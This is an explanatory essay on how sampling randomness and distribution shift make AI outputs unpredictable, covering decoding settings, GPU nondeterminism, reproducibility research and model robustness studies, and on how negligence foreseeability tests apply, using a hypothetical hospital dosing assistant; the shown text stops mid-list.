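# Sampling Randomness, Novel Conditions and the Legal Foreseeability of AI Failures

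## Two ways AI behaviour can be unpredictable, and the legal tests involved

An AI system can be unpredictable in two ways. It can give different outputs for the same input (*sampling randomness*), or it can receive inputs unlike those its developers trained and tested it on, so that nobody knows in advance how it will behave (*distributional unpredictability*). The difference matters in law because liability for accidental harm often depends on *foreseeability*, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the risk. Courts face this question when an injured patient sues a hospital, and a related one when prosecutors charge a military commander over crimes that troops committed.

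In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a hospital uses an assistant that runs on a language model. A nurse enters a prescription and the strength printed on the vial, and the assistant returns the volume to draw up. For 40 milligrams of a drug that comes at 20 milligrams per millilitre, the right answer is 2 millilitres.

In failure A, the assistant gets this right almost always, but in about 1 of 100,000 runs it returns 20 millilitres instead.

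In failure B, the hospital changes supplier. The drug is the same and its strength is still 20 milligrams per millilitre, but the new labels give this as 2%, meaning 2 grams per 100 millilitres. The assistant treats 2% as 2 milligrams per millilitre and returns 20 millilitres. It makes the same mistake with every prescription that nurses fill from the new vials.

Both failures give the patient the same tenfold overdose. A nurse who ran the prescription again would almost certainly catch failure A, but would not catch failure B this way because the result would be 20 every time.

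### How chance enters a language model's output

A language model produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Bryn Mawr College (2025) teaches that the software computes the probability of each possible next token from the text so far, then draws one token according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

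In theory, only the drawing step involves chance. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed after training, so the same input always leads to the same probabilities. In failure A, when the model reaches the volume, it assigns a probability of, say, 0.99999 to "2" and 0.00001 to "20", which gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing the wrong volume.

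*Temperature* is the setting that makes this choice more or less random. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the odds in favour of the right answer stay at about 100,000 to 1. They rise to about 10 billion to 1 at a temperature of 0.5 and fall to about 316 to 1 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. Engineers call this limit *greedy decoding*, or temperature zero. Real servers can still return varying answers at this setting because of small differences in how they carry out the arithmetic.

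The draw comes from a random-number generator, software whose numbers look random but are fully determined by a starting number, the *seed*, so using the same seed again produces the same draws. The seed determines which output is drawn but, unlike temperature, doesn't change the probability of a bad one.

None of this explains failure B, where the model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong number. A lower temperature would make that number even more likely.

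### Overall risk

To put both failures into one calculation, we need the *input distribution*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. The hospital has at least two, one for the prescriptions and labels that the developer used in testing and another for those that nurses enter on the wards. Software engineers have long called the second kind an operational profile, a term that *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) traces to a 1993 work by Musa. A common way to test software is to draw inputs at random from some distribution and count the failures. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) explains that this distribution should ideally match the operational profile, because estimates of how often the deployed system will fail assume that the profile is accurate.

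Overall risk is then

R = Σ q(x)·r(x)

where x is an input (everything the model receives, label included), q(x) is how often that input occurs in use, and r(x) is the chance of harm when it does. The sum runs over all inputs.

The formula adapts one that reliability engineers use for image classifiers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines the chance of a misclassification as the total probability of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Each input counts as 1 or 0 because the classifier either mislabels it or doesn't. A language model that samples its tokens can fail on the same input in some runs and not in others, so r(x) replaces the 1 or 0, and sampling randomness means that r(x) is strictly between them.

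Suppose the hospital fills 200,000 prescriptions a year, every familiar one carries the same 1-in-100,000 chance of error, and every wrong dose does harm. R is 0.00001. The hospital should expect about two overdoses a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. Lawyers call this *statistical knowledge*, which means knowing that an activity will harm someone over many repetitions, without knowing whom or when.

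Suppose the new supplier's vials now account for one prescription in fifty. The total of q(x) over those inputs rises from 0 to 0.02, and r(x) is 1 for each of them. R therefore rises to about 0.02, which is 2,000 times its previous value, and the hospital would have 4,000 overdoses a year unless someone notices.

This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the input distribution in testing and the one in use. Shifts are not all alike. If a bad winter doubles the number of children's prescriptions, and the developer has already measured the failure rate on children's prescriptions, then anyone can work out the new R by multiplying the new frequencies by the old failure rates. The trouble in failure B is that the shift brought in inputs whose r(x) nobody had measured. (An unfamiliar input can also have an r(x) of 0.3, say, in which case the hospital has both kinds of unpredictability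 at once.)

About 300,000 test runs on ordinary prescriptions would give a 95% chance of seeing failure A at least once. Failure B would not show up even in 300 million runs on the old labels, but a single run with a percentage label would have exposed it. The legal test for negligence is roughly whether someone should have thought to try that run.

### Where negligence law asks about foreseeability

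Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on AI harms. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker summarises the taskforce's account of negligence: a person is liable if they owe a duty of care, fall short of the required standard, and so cause foreseeable harm.

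American courts divide the claim more finely. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, lists five elements (duty, breach, factual causation, proximate cause and injury) and finds that courts examine foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause. How much foreseeability matters to each depends on the state, and on how far its courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American law from the American Law Institute. According to Steenson (2023), the Third Restatement excludes foreseeability from duty, puts it under breach, and replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability".

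*Duty* is the question, decided by judges, of whether the defendant owed this kind of person any care. A hospital clearly owes care to its patients, so the question matters more for a developer who has never met them. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that the Restatement's drafters wanted foreseeability removed from this step because judges were taking cases away from juries by ruling that the harm was unforeseeable and so there was no duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have also removed it, but most states have not. Abungu reports that most courts that consider foreseeability at this stage ask whether the particular injury or risk was foreseeable, and only a handful consistently ask about a general class of harm.

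A defendant is in *breach* if they took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and the jury normally decides whether they did. Everyone agrees that foreseeability is central to this question. Section 3 of the Restatement lists three main factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions. The list draws on a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) times its size (L).

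Because the legal test concerns foreseeable risk, P is a reasonable person's estimate of R rather than R itself. Zipursky stresses that this is the probability a reasonable person would have seen at the time, not in hindsight. For failure A, the hospital may have that estimate in its test results. For failure B, an honest estimate from the same results would have been 0.00001, which would have been wrong by a factor of two thousand. The hospital could still be liable, because a defendant need not actually have foreseen the risk. Zipursky notes a comment in the Restatement that reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is. Running one test on the new supplier's label would be such a step, at almost no cost.

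The exact injury also does not have to be foreseeable for there to be a breach. Abungu borrows an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Both drivers are equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

The test for *factual causation* is whether the harm would still have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. It does not depend on foreseeability. If a pharmacist's check would have stopped the 20-millilitre dose, the missing check is a cause of the overdose whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

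*Scope of liability* (proximate cause in older American usage, remoteness in English law) limits which consequences of a breach the defendant must answer for. The Restatement's test, quoted in *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010), confines liability to "harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Zipursky illustrates it with the stock case of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. The father was negligent because the gun might fire, so the bruised foot falls outside the scope of liability, even though anyone could foresee a child dropping a heavy object. The Restatement's drafters regarded their test as essentially consistent with a foreseeability test, and it mostly is, but the gun case shows that the two can give different results.

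An overdose looks like an easy case under either test, because the risk of overdose is what makes careless dosing negligent. But a lot depends on how one describes the risk. "The assistant might return a wrong dose" covers both failure A and failure B. "A new supplier might switch to percentages and the model might treat them as milligrams" covers only failure B, and sounds much harder to foresee. Abungu expects plaintiffs to argue for broad descriptions like the first and defendants for narrow ones like the second.

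Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes clear in *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* (2021) that this is not strict liability, because superiors have to take only the steps within their power.

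### What lawyers mean by "unpredictable"

Legal writing on AI often uses "unpredictable" for both kinds of failure, and also for opacity, the difficulty of working out why a system produced its output. The UK taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", and in Whittaker's summary autonomy means an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over the output. Failure A fits the first of these literally, but Failure B fits it only loosely, because the relationship between percentage labels and tenfold overdoses is perfectly regular, though the hospital hasn't discovered it yet. The loose wording matters little here because the taskforce's conclusion is general. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce as finding "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply to AI failures.

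The confusion does more damage when an author argues that some AI harms are legally unforeseeable. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) argue that nearly all legal liability, civil and criminal, presupposes foreseeability and that some AI systems cannot meet this requirement. They write that machine reasoning "always implies a certain probability of failure" and, in the same sentence, that the failures tend to come in ways humans don't expect. These are separate claims. A developer can measure a probability of failure and a hospital can plan for it, as with the two overdoses a year.

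Their three examples all support the second claim. One is a classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them, another is a face-recognition system that a pair of colourful glasses could fool, and the third is an image classifier that mistook a school bus for an ostrich after an attacker added noise invisible to humans. Each is a failure on a peculiar input, and random draws explain none of them. The wolf case is also awkward for the argument because the experimenters foresaw the failure and produced it on purpose by choosing wolf pictures with snow.

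Opacity is different from both kinds of unpredictability, although Abungu, like many others, treats "opacity and unpredictability" as a pair. Perhaps nobody can explain why the model in failure A assigns "20" a probability of 1 in 100,000, but the hospital can still know the rate. A one-line spreadsheet formula that divides the prescribed milligrams by the number on the label is transparent and involves no randomness, but it would give the wrong answer the first time a label showed a percentage.

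## Where random variation in AI output comes from

Random variation in AI output has two sources. One is the random draw of each token, called sampling. The other is the arithmetic behind the probabilities, which can give slightly different results from one run to the next even with sampling off. The hospital or its supplier can usually choose the sampling setting, while the arithmetic depends on how the company running the servers has set them up.

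### Deliberate sampling

Before it has any probabilities, a model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Engineers call these scores *logits*. They can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. A formula called the *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling.

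Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the formula for a customer-service *agent*, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do next. In a version cut down to three tokens, each token stands for an action: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35) or ask the customer to clarify (1.0). At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86 and 2.72. They add up to 18.76, so the probability of looking up the order is 12.18/18.76, or about 65%. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the leader:

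| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask to clarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 20.6% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.0% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.999% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs that accept the setting usually switch to greedy decoding instead.

The software in effect lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, then generates a random number in that range to select an action. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order occupies the line from 0 to 0.649, escalation runs from there to 0.855, and asking for clarification takes up the rest. A draw of 0.70 therefore selects escalation. At a temperature of 0.5, the same draw would select looking up the order, because the segment for that action extends to 0.870. Reusing the seed produces 0.70 again, and therefore the same action, as long as the boundaries between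 segments haven't moved.

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the hospital example, "2" has a probability of 0.99999, so a top-p of 0.95 would leave only that token, and the assistant could never draw "20". Greedy decoding would also prevent failure A.

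Operators still have reasons to leave sampling on. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding can make text repetitive. Joshi and colleagues point to large gains on maths problems when a model samples several solutions and the software chooses an answer by vote.

### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so the variation that remains on real servers must come from the arithmetic. The explanation starts with rounding.

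Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 rounds the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

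A language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. Graphics processors (GPUs) do them quickly by splitting long sums into pieces, adding the pieces in parallel and combining the subtotals. How the software splits a sum depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A busy server regroups requests from different users as they arrive and finish. A nurse's request might share a batch with 7 others at nine o'clock and with 30 others at ten, and the same sums would then round differently.

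Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, show how sensitive the arithmetic is to batch size. They ran the same calculation for one request at twelve batch sizes between 1 and 64, using a standard library from the GPU maker NVIDIA. At eleven of them, the result differed from the one the request got on its own.

This variation can arise because the server processes requests in batches, and the batches change. The individual GPU routines can give the same result every time for the same batch. Hydari and Iqbal report that engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found in 2025 that the common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, was incomplete. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the "input" means everything the server is processing at a given moment,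 the server may be perfectly deterministic, even though each user sees outputs vary for no visible reason.

Besides batching, caching can also make output vary. Servers save time by storing their computations for the opening of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way, and the stored numbers can differ slightly from freshly computed ones. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies this effect by sending requests one at a time, so that the batch can't vary. *Vosti* (2026) adds that servers also cut long prompts into chunks, and concludes that repeatable output requires consistency across the whole serving system, not just in the GPU routines.

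These differences are tiny, and they usually don't matter because the leading token is so far ahead. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which two tokens are nearly tied. A model continuing the sentence "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding the same numbers in a different order could change these probabilities to 0.499 and 0.500, and greedy decoding would then choose "butter".

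In one run recorded by Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Once two runs choose different tokens, they continue different texts, and every later probability can change. This may affect only the wording of a chat reply, but it may change an agent's action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another.

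A fixed seed doesn't prevent this variation. With sampling on, rounding slightly moves the boundaries between tokens on the line from 0 to 1, so a draw very close to a boundary can select a different token. *CoRun* (2026) notes that the same prompt can produce different text even when users fix the seed and the sampling settings.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often near-ties occur under greedy decoding. At a typical position, the leading token was at least 50 times as probable as the runner-up, but at about 1% of positions it was at most about 10% more probable. Moving a model that runs in BF16 to another type of GPU typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by 6 or 7%. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 0.3% chance of a different choice at each token, and so a chance of at least one different choice of about 60% over 300 tokens and 96% over 1,000.

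In Failure A, the right answer leads by about 100,000 to 1, so a 7% change in that ratio could not turn "2" into "20" under greedy decoding. The risk is greater if the assistant writes several pages of reasoning before it gives a volume, because a small change at an early near-tie could change the reasoning and lead to a different number.

### How much outputs vary

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on five sets of maths and programming problems. Two were *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers ran each model in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated the tests in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16-bit, but more precise) and FP32 (32-bit, and far more precise than either).

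The widest spread in accuracy came from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Number format | Standard deviation of accuracy | Standard deviation of output length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the BF16 results as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the full range was wider. With 12 configurations, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means the best and worst accuracies were at least 17 points apart.

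The AIME result overstates the usual effect, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point in BF16, although more than 90% of its responses differed in some way between configurations. A hospital may therefore have a good idea of how often a model's answers will be wrong, even if it can't predict the wording of the next one.

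Averaging also reduces variation when sampling is on. Yuan and colleagues ran the AIME problems at a temperature of 0.7 and compared the reasoning model's average accuracy across six configurations. In BF16, the standard deviation was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when they averaged 64. All four models they tested were small, with about 7 or 8 billion weights, so the figures for today's largest models could be quite different.

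### Repeatable output and its cost

Outputs vary on most servers as operators normally run them, but engineers can achieve *bitwise reproducibility*, which means getting exactly the same output every time from the same input and software. Doing so slows the system or uses more memory, and it works only while the operator keeps the environment fixed. Some legal writing treats the variation as unavoidable. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, attributes it to GPU hardware, calls it "inescapable" and wrongly says that an AI system "cannot simply be built to be deterministic".

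The simplest way to reduce this variation is to use more precise arithmetic. In FP32, 2.2% of the reasoning model's responses to the 500 maths problems differed between configurations, compared with over 90% in BF16. But Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores most of the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. With LayerCast, responses differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

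Extra precision makes changes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues found that ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changed tokens, and that the changes don't stop at any level of precision. LayerCast still relies on a library that may add numbers in a different order on each type of GPU.

Their own system, ReproFuse, adds numbers in a fixed order that depends only on the dimensions of the calculation. The order is therefore the same on every GPU, and for batches of up to 64 it doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. They tested it on three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). In all seven test calculations, the *linear layers* (the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's arithmetic) gave results identical to the last bit on all three. With LayerCast, none of the seven matched on all three.

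Cooper and colleagues then ran three complete models on four sets of problems, again with greedy decoding. In ordinary BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems produced text that differed between at least two of the GPU types. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less. ReproFuse reduced it to zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set. In the twelfth, one problem (0.08%) produced different text, although the final answer was the same on all three GPUs. The difference came from *attention*, the part of the model that combines information from different places in the text, because ReproFuse doesn't control the order of addition there. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

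The researchers also found a source of variation unrelated to arithmetic. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When a series of tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical runs had different inputs, and up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs when they would otherwise have matched. The changed date caused these differences, although they looked like hardware variation. They were not sampling randomness, and no seed or arithmetic fix would have prevented them. Anyone trying to reproduce an output that led to an overdose would need the full text the model received, including any date, as well as what the nurse typed.

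Repeatable output is easier to get on a single type of server, and engineers had managed it by 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The mode uses routines from Thinking Machines Lab that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When the developers tested prompts over 50 trials with varying batches, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode gave exactly one in every test. With sampling on, the deterministic mode still always gives the same output for the same input and seed.

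The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original version. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that the developers took these timings with SGLang's store of reusable work switched off, so they don't show how much determinism slows the system for an operator who relies on that store. The first release didn't support *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and it guaranteed repeatable output only for models running on one or two GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, addresses the dependence on the number of GPUs.

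Other researchers are trying to reduce the overhead of repeatable output. *CoRun* pads each batch to a fixed size during text generation to keep the order of addition the same. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes letting the server generate text in the ordinary way, checking it against a fixed-order calculation, and rolling back whenever the two disagree. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is then roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable output. A hospital's supplier could use such a system for dosing questions and run everything else at full speed. But *LLM-42* observes that operators still use deterministic modes mostly for debugging and verification.

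Even Joshi and colleagues, who argue against making determinism the default, accept that engineers can achieve it. This matters in a negligence case because nobody is careless for failing to do the impossible, but a court using the Hand formula can weigh a 34% slowdown against the harm that repeatable output would prevent.

### What a hosted service can change

Most of these methods are available only to whoever controls the servers. A hospital that uses a model over the internet controls its prompts and a few settings, while the provider controls the batches, the GPUs, the software and the model itself. Joshi and colleagues warn that a provider may replace a model with a new version under the same name without notice.

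Some model names are meant to refer to a model that changes. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. The company recommends other models for commercial products. Customers can ask for a dated version instead, but only until OpenAI shuts it down. The API reference page *Create chat completion* lists a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, sixteen months after the version's date. An injured patient's lawyers could easily want to rerun a prescription after the version has been shut down.

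Seeds don't solve the problem. The same reference page marks the seed setting as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI discourages its use and may remove it. It promises only a "best effort" at repeatable output and says that determinism "is not guaranteed". Customers are supposed to watch for changes in a code called the *system fingerprint*, which OpenAI describes as identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. Even a matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee a matching output. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, warns that responses can still vary when the seed and the fingerprint are both the same. OpenAI also encourages new projects to use a newer interface, Responses, which has no seed setting according to a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*

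An agent's output can also vary because of changes outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't stop a web page or database entry from changing, or a connection from timing out. If the hospital's assistant looked up each drug in an online database, it might give different answers to the same prescription because someone had edited an entry between runs. They recommend recording the full input, the decoding settings and everything that outside tools returned, so that investigators can replay the run, at least approximately. If the provider has since retired the model, those records may be the only way to find out what happened.

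## Why AI systems fail under conditions not covered by testing

Repeatable output would not prevent failure B, in which the assistant misreads every percentage label in the same way. A test measures a system only on the inputs it includes, and a model can do well on those for reasons that don't carry over to other inputs.

### Forms of distribution shift

Researchers write the input distribution as P(x), and the probability that y is the right answer for input x as P(y|x). *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which of the two changes.

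P(x) can change because familiar inputs become more or less common. If a hospital updates its screening routine, a blood test that doctors rarely ordered may become standard. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) warns that a model trained on few such results may use them poorly. Proportions can also differ between sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a third data set. All the models performed worse when transferred between institutions, but the patients' ages also differed, so the proportions may not be the main cause.

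P(x) can also change because new kinds of input appear, as the percentage labels did. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, because nurses said there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that the new mix of cases may have caused the excess alerts.

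Researchers usually also count a change in P(y|x) as a distribution shift, called *concept shift*, even if the inputs stay the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles, where the same article can be local news for one newspaper and world news for another. In the dosing example, the ward might start diluting the drug to half strength before injecting it. A nurse would enter the same prescription and label as before, and the assistant would still return 2 millilitres, but the right answer would now be 4.

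In the formula R = Σ q(x)·r(x), changed proportions and new kinds of input both alter q(x), the frequency of each input. Concept shift instead raises r(x), the chance of harm, on inputs that the assistant used to get right, without changing q(x). Old test results therefore become misleading even for inputs that the developer tested thoroughly.

A hospital may not hear from anyone else that the inputs to an AI device have changed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) points out that the US database of medical device problems provides no way to report such a change, because the change isn't itself an "adverse event".

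### What a test result leaves out

If p(x) is the share of test runs that use input x, and r(x) is the system's failure rate on that input, the test estimates Σ p(x)·r(x). An input that was never tested has p(x) = 0, so it adds zero to the sum whatever its failure rate, and the result contains no information about it.

Take a cruder dosing assistant, again with invented figures:

| Kind of prescription | Share of test | Share in use | Chance of harm |
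|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, label in mg/mL | 90% | 70% | 0.1% |
| Child, label in mg/mL | 10% | 25% | 1% |
| Any patient, label in % | 0 | 5% | unknown |

The test gives an overall risk of 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or 0.19%. In use, the first two rows contribute 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0032, and the third contributes 0.05 times an unknown failure rate between 0 and 1. The real risk is therefore between 0.32% and 5.32%. More runs of the same test would barely narrow that range, because an assistant that reads percentages perfectly would have the same test score as one that always gets them wrong.

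Percentage labels may be similar enough to other labels that a model which handles one can handle the other, as a developer might argue. But that argument rests on an assumption about how the model reaches its answers, and the test score doesn't support it.

### Learned shortcuts

One reason the assumption can fail is that models learn *shortcuts*, patterns that lead to right answers in the training and test data but not in use. The snow behind the wolves was one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink improved its score on images from the same source, but in use it would have to classify lesions before a doctor had marked them.

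Large general-purpose models take shortcuts too. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal. Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer these questions without the accompanying images. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, while guessing would get 20%.

The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This made the questions easier when the images were included, and GPT-5's score rose to 91%. Without the images, its score fell to 20%, which suggests that it had been relying on associations between questions and their usual options. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data, since many are public. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3% without images because it often refused to answer, as a hospital would want it to.

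In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. They also found that newer models did better than older ones, and several generations of models have come out since.

### Underspecification

The ink shortcut improved the classifier's score, so any copy trained on the same images would probably learn it. D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases where the training data leave a question open. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on the test. For example, if no label in the assistant's training data used percentages, a model that reads 2% as 20 milligrams per millilitre would fit the data as well as one that reads it as 2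 milligrams per millilitre. Chance details of training, such as the random starting values of a model's weights, may then determine which model the developer gets.

To test this, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their *training seed*, the seed for the random numbers used in training. All scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on damaged ones.

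In one study, ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease behaved much alike on images from the four types of camera in the training data, but varied more on images from a fifth type. Only 287 images came from that fifth type, but a statistical test indicated that the small number alone was unlikely to explain the difference.

The problem persists in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model built on a language model six times, each with a different training seed. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed affected little more than the order of the training examples and which connections the software randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobook recordings like those in the training data, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one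 another. On Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, the error rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the audiobooks did worst.

Larger and more varied training sets reduced the seed's effect on differences in accuracy between demographic groups but didn't eliminate it. Increasing model size may also help. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger language models trained from different seeds became more similar late in training, while those of the smaller models never did.

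Unlike the seed that controls a model's output, a training seed has its effects before the hospital buys the assistant, and the finished model may make the same mistake every time. To the hospital, that mistake is a case of distributional unpredictability, even though its origin was random.

### How current models respond to altered conditions

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on clinical cases in tidy form and then in a form closer to what patients say. Five models got 39 right out of 40 tidy cases that tested whether they could recognise clinical priorities.

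Differences were larger when a patient's account contradicted the medical findings, as when a patient denied drinking but blood tests pointed to alcohol damage. GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgments it had got right on the tidy versions of the cases, compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. A small model with extra medical training reversed half of its correct judgments, up from 27% before that training. The samples were small (GPT-5's 27% was nine cases), but the gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek was statistically significant.

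The broadest recent study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the study used only the 26 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors.

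#### Consistency

Each agent attempted every task five times. To measure *outcome consistency*, the researchers calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the results. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the measure is of repeatability, not correctness. An assistant with failure B would therefore score 1 for consistency on percentage labels.

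Outcome consistency was low across all 15 models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so that any remaining variation would come from sources such as rounding. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran at their providers' default settings, and some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling. On GAIA the agents also used the live web, so a page could have changed between attempts. The study shows that the agents' results varied, but not how much each cause contributed.

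#### Robustness

*Robustness* was the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers altered three things:

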